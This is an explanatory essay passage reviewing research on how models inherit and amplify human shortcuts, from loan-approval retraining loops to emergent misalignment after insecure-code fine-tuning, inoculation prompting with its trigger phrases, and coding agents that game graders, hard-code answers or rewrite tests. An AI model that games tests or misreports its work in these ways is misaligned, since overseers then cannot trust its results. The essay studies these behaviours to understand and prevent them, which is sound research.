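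Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on photographs of activities in which women were the majority. Women made up 70% of the people in the original labels, but the first model labeled 90% of the people as women. This gap makes δ 20 points, so the theory's limit of five times δ is 100 points, which is too high to be useful. After 16 rounds in which models labeled 80% of the new pictures, the share labeled as women had reached 97%. When people labeled half of the new pictures, the share still reached 95%. Over the same rounds, the labels for activities with more men moved toward all men.

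The loop was far more stable on a set of AI-generated pictures. Half of them showed dogs, and the first model predicted close to the right number of dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% of new labels coming from models, the share labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The models also became more accurate because they had more data to learn from.

Retraining a language model on its own output can strengthen or weaken a tendency found in human text. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on data that included its own sentence completions. When the model searched for the most likely completion, the average number of quotation marks in its output, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds. When it sampled completions instead, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Toxic language became less common when the model searched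 for the most likely text, falling from 14.5% of outputs to 11.5%. Because 23% of the original text was toxic, the first model was already less toxic than its data, and retraining widened the gap.

Taori and Hashimoto assume that people's labels stay the same, which may be optimistic. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people who worked with a biased network became more biased themselves. If loan officers also become more biased, their new decisions will do less to limit the model's bias.

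At the loan office, the undated copy with a threshold rule already approves every borderline file, so retraining can't raise its approval rate, but it can make the tendency harder to undo. If the copy takes over 80% of borderline decisions and the bank adds each quarter's decisions to the data, the recorded approval rate rises from 60% to 76% after one quarter and eventually approaches 92%. If the bank then switched to sampling, its approval rate would still be higher than the officers' 60%.

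Retraining can also preserve a target's effect after the target is gone. Suppose head office drops the target and the officers go back to approving 45% of borderline files. If the bank trained only on officers' decisions, the recorded approval rate would eventually fall below one half and the copy would stop approving every borderline file. But if the copy makes more than about 9% of the new decisions, its own approvals keep the recorded rate above one half, and it continues to approve them all indefinitely.

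## Whether the model learns the act or the disposition behind it

Retraining can make a target's influence last, and that influence might also spread beyond loan decisions. Suppose the bank fine-tunes a language model on its officers' records, then also uses it to answer customers and write reports for head office. If the model has learned only the act of approving borderline files, the target shouldn't affect these other tasks. But the model may have learned to behave like an employee who cares more about meeting the target than about the bank. It might then hide a fee from a customer or a bad loan from head office, although no officer in the records did either.

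The training formula rewards a model only for matching recorded actions in recorded situations, which it can do without any account of motives, so it may learn only the act. But language models have trained on text by many kinds of people, and working out what kind of person is writing helps them predict what comes next. For example, careless programmers' bugs come in clusters, so recognizing a careless programmer helps a model predict more bugs. A model may therefore learn the disposition and apply it in other situations. Either kind of model could match the officers' lending records equally well, so a test has to use situations that the records don't cover.

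### Different motives for the same decisions

An engineer can't determine why the officers acted as they did from their behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all of the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R), and different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same behavior.

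Suppose an officer declines a borderline file in week five and approves an identical one in week twelve. At least three pairs fit:

| What the officer wants | How the officer plans | Week 5 | Week 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To meet the target in the last four weeks, and to lend carefully before then | Without mistakes | Decline | Approve |
| To lend carefully all quarter | Becomes too optimistic about applicants late in the quarter | Decline | Approve |
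| The exact opposite of the first officer | Always picks the least wanted option | Decline | Approve |

If head office dropped the target, the first officer would go back to declining such files and the second might not. But the second officer's optimism may come from the target rather than the time of year, in which case both would go back. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further experiment could help. Even then, every reward function fits, because each can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is.

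Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The third officer's program is barely longer than the first's, since it only adds two minus signs. The explanation that a person wants nothing and just does what they do is also among the simplest. A realistic account is probably longer because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, though Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument for this.

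Choosing between the pairs therefore requires assumptions that don't come from the behavior, such as that people usually try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people must share some of them, because people often agree about each other's motives.

### Learning the demonstrator's flaws

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make few assumptions and learn the rest from data. They assumed a demonstrator has the same bias in all similar tasks. They also assumed either that engineers know what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks, or that the demonstrator plans almost perfectly.

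The demonstrators were programs that moved around small mazes in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others had a human-like flaw, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. Half of them also made random errors. A neural network inferred each demonstrator's goal, and the researchers calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal.

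| How the network treated the demonstrators | Average share of the available reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed random errors but no bias | 80% |
| Learned the bias from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learned the bias, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned the bias with no starting point | 3% |

With no starting point, the inferred goals were almost worthless, as the theorem would suggest. The other two ways of learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned imprecisely. When demonstrators made no random errors, an exact calculation that assumed perfect planning earned 88% to 99% of the reward. For every kind of bias, it beat the network that had learned from known goals, which earned 81% to 92%. But random errors could reduce the exact calculation's score to 9%.

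At the loan office, the nine weeks without pressure could serve as the tasks with known goals. But the assumption that officers have the same bias throughout doesn't hold, because the target changes their decisions only in the last four weeks.

### Predicting what people do, or what they think

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that many algorithms predict behavior when their makers want to know what people think or prefer. They compare inferring these mental states from behavior to sonar, which needs physics to turn the timing of echoes into distances. In one of their examples, an imaginary smart pantry restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner keeps only small bags of Doritos to limit temptation, but eats whatever is there, so the pantry orders larger and larger bags.

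The same gap exists for experts. Engineers usually use radiologists' diagnoses to train models that read x-rays, although some studies suggest errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such model that accounts for fatigue, and say the data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working. They also imagine a robot baseball umpire that learns from human umpires' calls. It would copy their irregular oval strike zone instead of the rectangle in the rulebook.

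Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviors that take different amounts of thought. If people often click on a kind of article but seldom finish it, clicks are probably a poor guide to what they like. Engineers could also survey a small number of people about what they want, then use the answers to correct a model trained on a much larger set of behavioral data. They admit that no formal techniques yet combine psychology and machine learning in this way.

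The bank could try something similar by asking officers to reconsider a few hundred old files. It would have to do this when no bonus was at stake, since the volume bonus in Cole and colleagues' experiment raised even the credit ratings that didn't affect officers' pay. It would also be assuming that an officer's unhurried answer is the one that should count.

### A preference that people never showed

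Language models have trained on many explanations of why people do things, so they may already make assumptions about motives. In August 2026, Yechiam and Tarabeih reported in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models can make bad ones. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In half of the 400 sessions, the prompt reported choices such as people preferring 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The other half swapped the names. Almost anyone would take 12 over 11, so these choices don't show that people like one currency more.

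The models then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and a sure amount in one currency. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. This bias was about as strong as in a companion study where people had a real preference and gave up 12 Tanas for 11 Tenits. It weakened when the sure amount was worth less than the lottery. In its written answers, GPT-4o always treated the choices as a sign of preference.

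The prompt also included the claim that people "tend to treat them differently", which invites this reading, so some of the effect may come from the wording. The models saw the behavior in the prompt, not in training data, and both date from 2024. But another experiment in the study also suggests shallow copying, because the models adopted a group's attitude to losses to about the same degree whether the group had 43 people or 10,583.

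Yechiam and Tarabeih call this mimicry, but the models inferred a preference that the act didn't show and applied it to new choices. A model that treated loan records the same way might infer from the approvals in week twelve that applicants are more trustworthy at that time of year.

### The same code with a different reason

Fine-tuning experiments are more direct evidence, because they put the behavior in the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models on coding requests where every answer included a security flaw that the user hadn't requested, without mentioning it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect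 was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley and co-authors also trained models on two control data sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because the code was identical and only the apparent motive changed. The difference in results is hard to explain if a model learns only the act.

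Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching purpose had not fully removed the effect. They asked fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had AI judges score the answers. Models trained on the teaching data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the question was part of a request for class materials, they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o, the rate on these requests was only 0.3%.

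### Gaming a grader on harmless tasks

Secretly writing insecure code looks malicious, but most workplace shortcuts don't. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) tested a milder behavior by training models on examples of gaming the grader on harmless tasks, and reported that this also led to broader misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) repeated the training on GPT-4.1 with the same data. The model again gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained on similar examples without the gaming did not. Of these experiments, training on examples of gaming the grader is the closest to copying a worker who games a target.

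But a model's idea of the person behind the examples can be crude. Tan and colleagues also produced misaligned answers by training GPT-4.1 to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training it to express popular tastes didn't have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives bad intentions in the data, even though a taste for bad recorder music is harmless. Perhaps training on any example unlike the usual helpful assistant can also weaken the assistant's other habits.

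### Stating the motive in the prompt

If a model changes its general behavior to account for its training examples, then giving it another way to account for them should reduce the change. Tan and colleagues did this with a method they call inoculation prompting. They gave every training example a short instruction to show the unwanted trait, then tested the model without the instruction.

The training formula suggests why the instruction might work. If a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 1%, training can raise the log probability of that answer by up to 4.6. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 80%, training can add only about 0.2, so it should change the model's general behavior less. An instruction that mentioned coding but not flaws did not help, which fits this explanation.

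GPT-4.1 gave far fewer misaligned answers when its training examples of insecure code, grader-gaming or odd tastes included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It still showed the narrow behavior from those examples, such as writing insecure code, so the method mostly blocked the disposition but not the act.

A more specific instruction can also block the act. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. The bank could likewise add a line about the quarterly target to the files from the last four weeks, then leave the line out when it uses the model.

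In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method. They tested it by training a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown in the problem, and used two hidden tests to check whether a solution worked. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only the visible test, the model later wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than it did after ordinary training. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a cheat. When half the examples were correct solutions, it did better than before fine-tuning with all four instructions.

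The most serious limitation for tacit incentives is that someone has to know about the unwanted behavior and describe it. A bank whose managers don't know about the end-of-quarter push can't write the line about the target. Wording can also matter in unpredictable ways. In a test on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. In preliminary experiments, longer training weakened the protection. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested also became more willing to produce the unwanted behavior when asked.

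### When the behavior comes back

Anthropic has reported using the method on at least two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The same paper cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning, and that part of the benefit comes from having any fixed prompt during training. A fixed prompt can't explain the whole benefit, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as not to use the programming language C#, worked much worse.

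The larger problem is that the unwanted behavior can return. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after inoculated training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another test, they trained it on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked their name, models trained without the instruction said they were Hitler 31% of the time, while seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. But the inoculated models nearly always gave that answer when the training instruction was restored, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger it.

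Training a model on its own answers can weaken these triggers. After inoculated training on wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time when it saw the training instruction again if it had written the trivia answers itself, and about 22% of the time if another model had written them. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

Replacing an ordinary instruction with an invented word doesn't remove the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts that mentioned a quarantine raised a model's misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts will act as triggers. A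 better predictor is whether a prompt puts the model in an internal state like the one the training instruction produced. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes narrowing the set of triggers by adding clean examples with other prompts, including neutral ones and ones that negate the training instruction.

### Records that mix good and bad work

Most of these data sets were uniform by design, with the same fault in every example, while workplace records mix shortcuts with careful work. Mixing might seem to solve the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave few misaligned answers to the standard questions, even if up to 90% of the examples were insecure code. But misalignment was much more common when an instruction told the models to format their answers like code:

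| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, answers formatted like code | GPT-4.1, answers formatted like code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22% | 31% |
| 90% | 25% | 43% |

Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations didn't fully remove the effect. A GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time with the code instruction, about ten times its rate without the instruction.

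Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. A bank that tested its model only on ordinary customer questions could miss a similar trigger, such as a mention of the quarter's end.

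Even in these mixtures, the bad examples always had a distinguishing feature. Insecure answers appeared only in code, and poison only in fish dishes. But in the bank's records, the same officers handle the same kinds of files, carefully in one week and with the target in mind in another. Without the date, a model may have no cue for when to show the disposition. It might then learn a weak version that appears everywhere, or none at all, and these experiments don't show which.

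## Whether coding models exceed programmers' own shortcuts

Coding models have trained on a great deal of public code, which mixes careful and hurried work, much as the bank's records do. The same programmer may think hard about one function and rush the next to meet a deadline, and the code seldom shows which functions were rushed.

Teams rarely ask for shortcuts, but their routines can reward them. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the project's shared code. If the change passes automated tests and a colleague's review, the programmer can close the ticket for the work. A failed test delays the programmer immediately, whereas the extra work caused by hard-to-maintain code falls to someone else a year later. A reviewer in a hurry may check little beyond the test results.

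These incentives encourage programmers to copy an existing function instead of reusing it, write a password directly into the code, or fix a bug without adding a test that would catch it if it came back. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) cites a 2017 study of 61 Java projects. In half of the projects, fewer than a quarter of the commits (saved changes) that fixed bugs also changed tests. The paper also cites an older finding that programmers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, though the code those deleted tests checked usually no longer existed.

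### A study made up of human mistakes

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues collected 16,899 one-line mistakes, each later corrected, from popular Java projects. They gave Codex and similar models the code that came before each mistake and compared the models' continuations with both the mistake and the correction.

The largest version of Codex reproduced the mistake in 4,452 cases and the correction in 2,267, a ratio of about two to one. In the remaining 60% of cases, its output matched neither version. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand and found that about 90% were wrong in some other way. Across nine models, the ratio of reproduced mistakes to corrections ranged from 1.3 to 2.1.

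The researchers chose only cases in which programmers had made the mistake, and Codex repeated it in just 26% of them. Codex therefore did not amplify the programmers' mistakes, and the result does not show that it makes twice as many mistakes as people.

It doesn't show that Codex was more careful than people, either. Suppose that programmers have a 10% chance of making a certain slip at each of 1,000 places. A collection of their mistakes would include about 100 of those places. A perfect imitator would also have a 10% chance of slipping at each place, so it would repeat the mistake at about ten of the 100. It would seem to have avoided 90% of human errors, although it would make about as many as people do across all 1,000 places. To find out whether a model makes more or fewer mistakes than people, researchers would have to choose places without regard to whether the programmer had gone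 wrong there.

The ratio shows that these models were more likely to write the known mistake than the known correction. This may be because many programmers would make the same mistakes, or because the models had memorized old copies of the code. The mistakes that Codex reproduced had lasted a median of 265 commits in the original projects, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the correction. Earlier studies had found that automated checks generally miss bugs of this kind, so a programmer who only wants to pass the checks has little reason to look for them.

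Adding a short machine-written comment above the line brought the ratio close to one to one. The researchers had generated that comment from the corrected code, so it may have revealed the fix. But a comment generated from the buggy code also lowered Codex's ratio, to about 1.6. Jesse and colleagues suspect that comments lead the model to draw on better-maintained code, whereas bugs in a prompt have the opposite effect.

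Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, repeated the exercise with seven models, including GPT-4o, at 546 places where Java programmers had once made a mistake. The models wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones. GPT-4 got 12% of these lines right, compared with 30% in ordinary code, so the places where programmers had made mistakes were also harder for the model. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original mistake. For GPT-4o the figure was 83%, which may be a sign of memorization. Like the earlier study, this one is limited by the lack of a human error rate for the ordinary code.

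### Agents and people in the same projects

Coding agents carry out whole tasks and often sign the results. This lets researchers compare everyday work by agents and people, including work without mistakes.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.2 million commits from 2025 for new mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database. Mocks make tests faster and more predictable, but a test that uses one can pass even if the real component would fail. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied repetition in 617 pull requests to one Python project, scoring each by how closely any of its new functions resembled one already in the project.

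In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) collected 37,623 pull requests, 4,027 of them written by people, and searched the code in 8,933 of the pull requests for security smells. These are patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password in the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers scripts that set up servers and networks. It counts flaws that make new scripts harder to maintain. Most of these are failures to use shared storage for the record of what the script set up.

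| Habit | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test commits that add mocks, in projects with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% |
| Test commits that add mocks, in projects with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |
| Average repetition score (higher means more repetition) | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Pull requests whose new infrastructure scripts have a maintenance flaw | 39.4% | 39.8% |
| Pull requests with at least one security smell | 2.9% | 4.6% |

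Agents showed more repetition than people and, where they were most active, used mocks more. They matched people on infrastructure flaws and had fewer security smells. Some of the work counted as human may have been done by agents that left no trace.

Hora and Robbes compared agents' use of mocks with that of other contributors to the same projects, which makes the comparison fair in one respect. But they classed the difference as small in the 179 busier projects and negligible in the other 282. They also did not adjust for the kind of work. If people ask agents to write more tests that involve outside services, agents will need more mocks even if they are no more inclined to take shortcuts.

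The repetition scores are weaker evidence because they come from one project. The score depends on the closest match, so a pull request with many new functions is more likely to score high. In a wider sample of Python projects, Huang and colleagues also found less anger and disgust in reviewers' comments on agents' code than on people's. They suggest that agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant.

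Evidence on how closely people review agents' work is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among reviewed pull requests in the same projects, people alone reviewed 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by humans. But joint reviews by people and AI were more common for agents' work. Including these, people helped review 42% of the agents' pull requests and 47% of the human-written ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code.

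### Fewer exposed passwords and more new tests

Agents outperformed people most clearly on security smells. The odds that a pull request contained one were 37% lower for agents. Much of the difference came from hard-coded passwords and other credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Hard-coding a password is a typical human shortcut because it makes a program work immediately and causes trouble only later.

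Averages across all agents hide large differences between products. Security smells appeared in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 2.5% of those from OpenAI's Codex agent, and 9.5% of Claude Code's, which is about twice the human rate. Claude Code's pull requests were also much longer, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people, so they had more lines where a smell could appear. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

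Projects later reversed 6.1% of merged pull requests by Codex, 14.5% of those by the agent Devin, and 11.5% of those by people. These agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. Kraishan took the human pull requests only from projects where agents were also active, but the agents' figures include projects with no human comparison. People may also have used different agents for different kinds of work.

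Milanese and colleagues' data, which cover 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects, show the effect of matching most clearly. Overall, 60.1% of pull requests with agent involvement changed tests, compared with 59.4% of those without. But when the researchers compared pull requests within each project and adjusted for size, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high with an agent. The overall figures barely show this difference because projects vary both in how much they test and in how much they use agents.

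These agents did not skip tests more than human programmers do, but they did a different mix of testing work. Pull requests with agents had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests, but 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing ones and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting them. A programmer can often write a new test without understanding the old ones, whereas updating an old test requires working out what it was meant to check.

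Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the program's new behavior. An agent that stops once no tests fail has nothing prompting it to look at those. In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests covered 11 percentage points less of the relevant code, but this result comes from only 11 projects.

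A better comparison would give agents and people the same tasks. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to have agents redo work that programmers completed before 2021, then compare the technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later. They expect agents to add more of it, but have published only their design and hypotheses. Because the original fixes are public, the agents' models may have been trained on some of them, which could make the agents look more like people than they are.

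### Copied from programmers or rewarded by tests

Even a perfectly matched comparison wouldn't show where a coding agent's habit came from. After learning from human code, most agents go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The reward often depends on passing tests, so a shortcut that passes them gets the same reward as a real solution. An agent might use too many mocks because programmers do, or because mocks help tests pass.

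*Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which the model exploited copies of the answer left in the project's files in 12% of attempts on one set of tasks, but in 43% of the rewarded attempts. Attempts that took this shortcut were therefore about five times as likely to be rewarded as those that didn't.

A model that imitated all of these attempts would keep taking the shortcut 12% of the time. Each new version could instead imitate only the rewarded attempts of the previous one, which is a crude form of reinforcement learning. If the success rates stayed the same, the model would then take the shortcut 43% of the time after one round, 80% after two and 96% after three. Maco-RL avoided this by removing the leaked answers and protecting the test files.

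Researchers can separate the effects of copying and reward by measuring how often the same model takes shortcuts after each stage of training. If its shortcut rate matches the demonstrators' after fine-tuning and jumps after reinforcement learning, the increase comes from the reward. They can also remove the shortcuts from the demonstrations and repeat the training to see whether the reward alone produces shortcuts.

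The choice of starting model also matters, because a newer model may already have learned shortcuts through reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used models from late 2024 because major developers have since made this kind of reinforcement learning a standard part of training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, measured cheating by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b before and after further reinforcement learning, but on one set of tasks the model often gamed the grader even before that training.

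*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two large models built from the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning without them. The test tasks could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or inventing results. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. On harder versions of the tasks, the rates were 3.9% and 22.3%.

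R1-Zero can't have learned its shortcuts from example answers in its later training, because that training included none. But V3's examples may have suppressed a habit that both models had acquired from pretraining, and Thaman did not test the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to shortcuts, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included reinforcement learning, took none on the standard tasks.

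### Two stages that do little alone

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) separated the stages more cleanly. They gave small models an arithmetic puzzle, which was to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file and can also edit the file that tests it. The reward depends almost entirely on passing the test, so a model can earn it by changing the test to accept anything. The researchers could check every solution themselves and count exactly how often a model passed by cheating.

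For demonstrations, they used 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without anyone asking for them. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, show what each stage contributed:

| Training | How often the model cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning only | Little or not at all |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations with 1.2% cheats | Close to 0% |
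| Fine-tuning with the cheats removed, then reinforcement learning | Close to 0% |
| Fine-tuning with 1.2% cheats, then reinforcement learning | 96% |

With imitation alone, the model cheated about as rarely as its demonstrator, so it roughly inherited the habit. Reinforcement learning then greatly amplified the cheating, but only when the demonstrations had included it. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already tries, and a few examples were enough to make it try cheating occasionally. The 96% cheating rate comes from always taking the model's most likely output. At a temperature of 1, the rate was 85%, so the method of choosing outputs added some of the exaggeration.

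The demonstrations also influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Two of the eight models, including this smaller one, started cheating without demonstrations, while Llama 3.1-8B didn't learn to cheat even with them. Copying and reward therefore do interact, but the effect depends on the model.

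As with the insecure code, the training also affected other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on ordinary programming problems and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests had gamed them, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose from 3% before training to 38% after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it stayed at 3% after fine-tuning, then rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

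The cheats got into the training data because the researchers, following common practice, kept every demonstration that passed the test. Other data sets collected this way have similar problems. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled rewarded attempts from one public collection of agents' work and found that 2.3% were wrong fixes that had passed the tests. Some of these may be honest mistakes, which wouldn't necessarily teach a model to cheat.

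A firm that trained a model on its programmers' accepted changes would be selecting demonstrations in much the same way. But o4-mini was trained with reinforcement learning, so its cheats may not have come from people. Testing whether the same thing happens to a human shortcut would require work that programmers did with and without a known incentive. One source might be a team's commits from before and after its managers set a target for test coverage.
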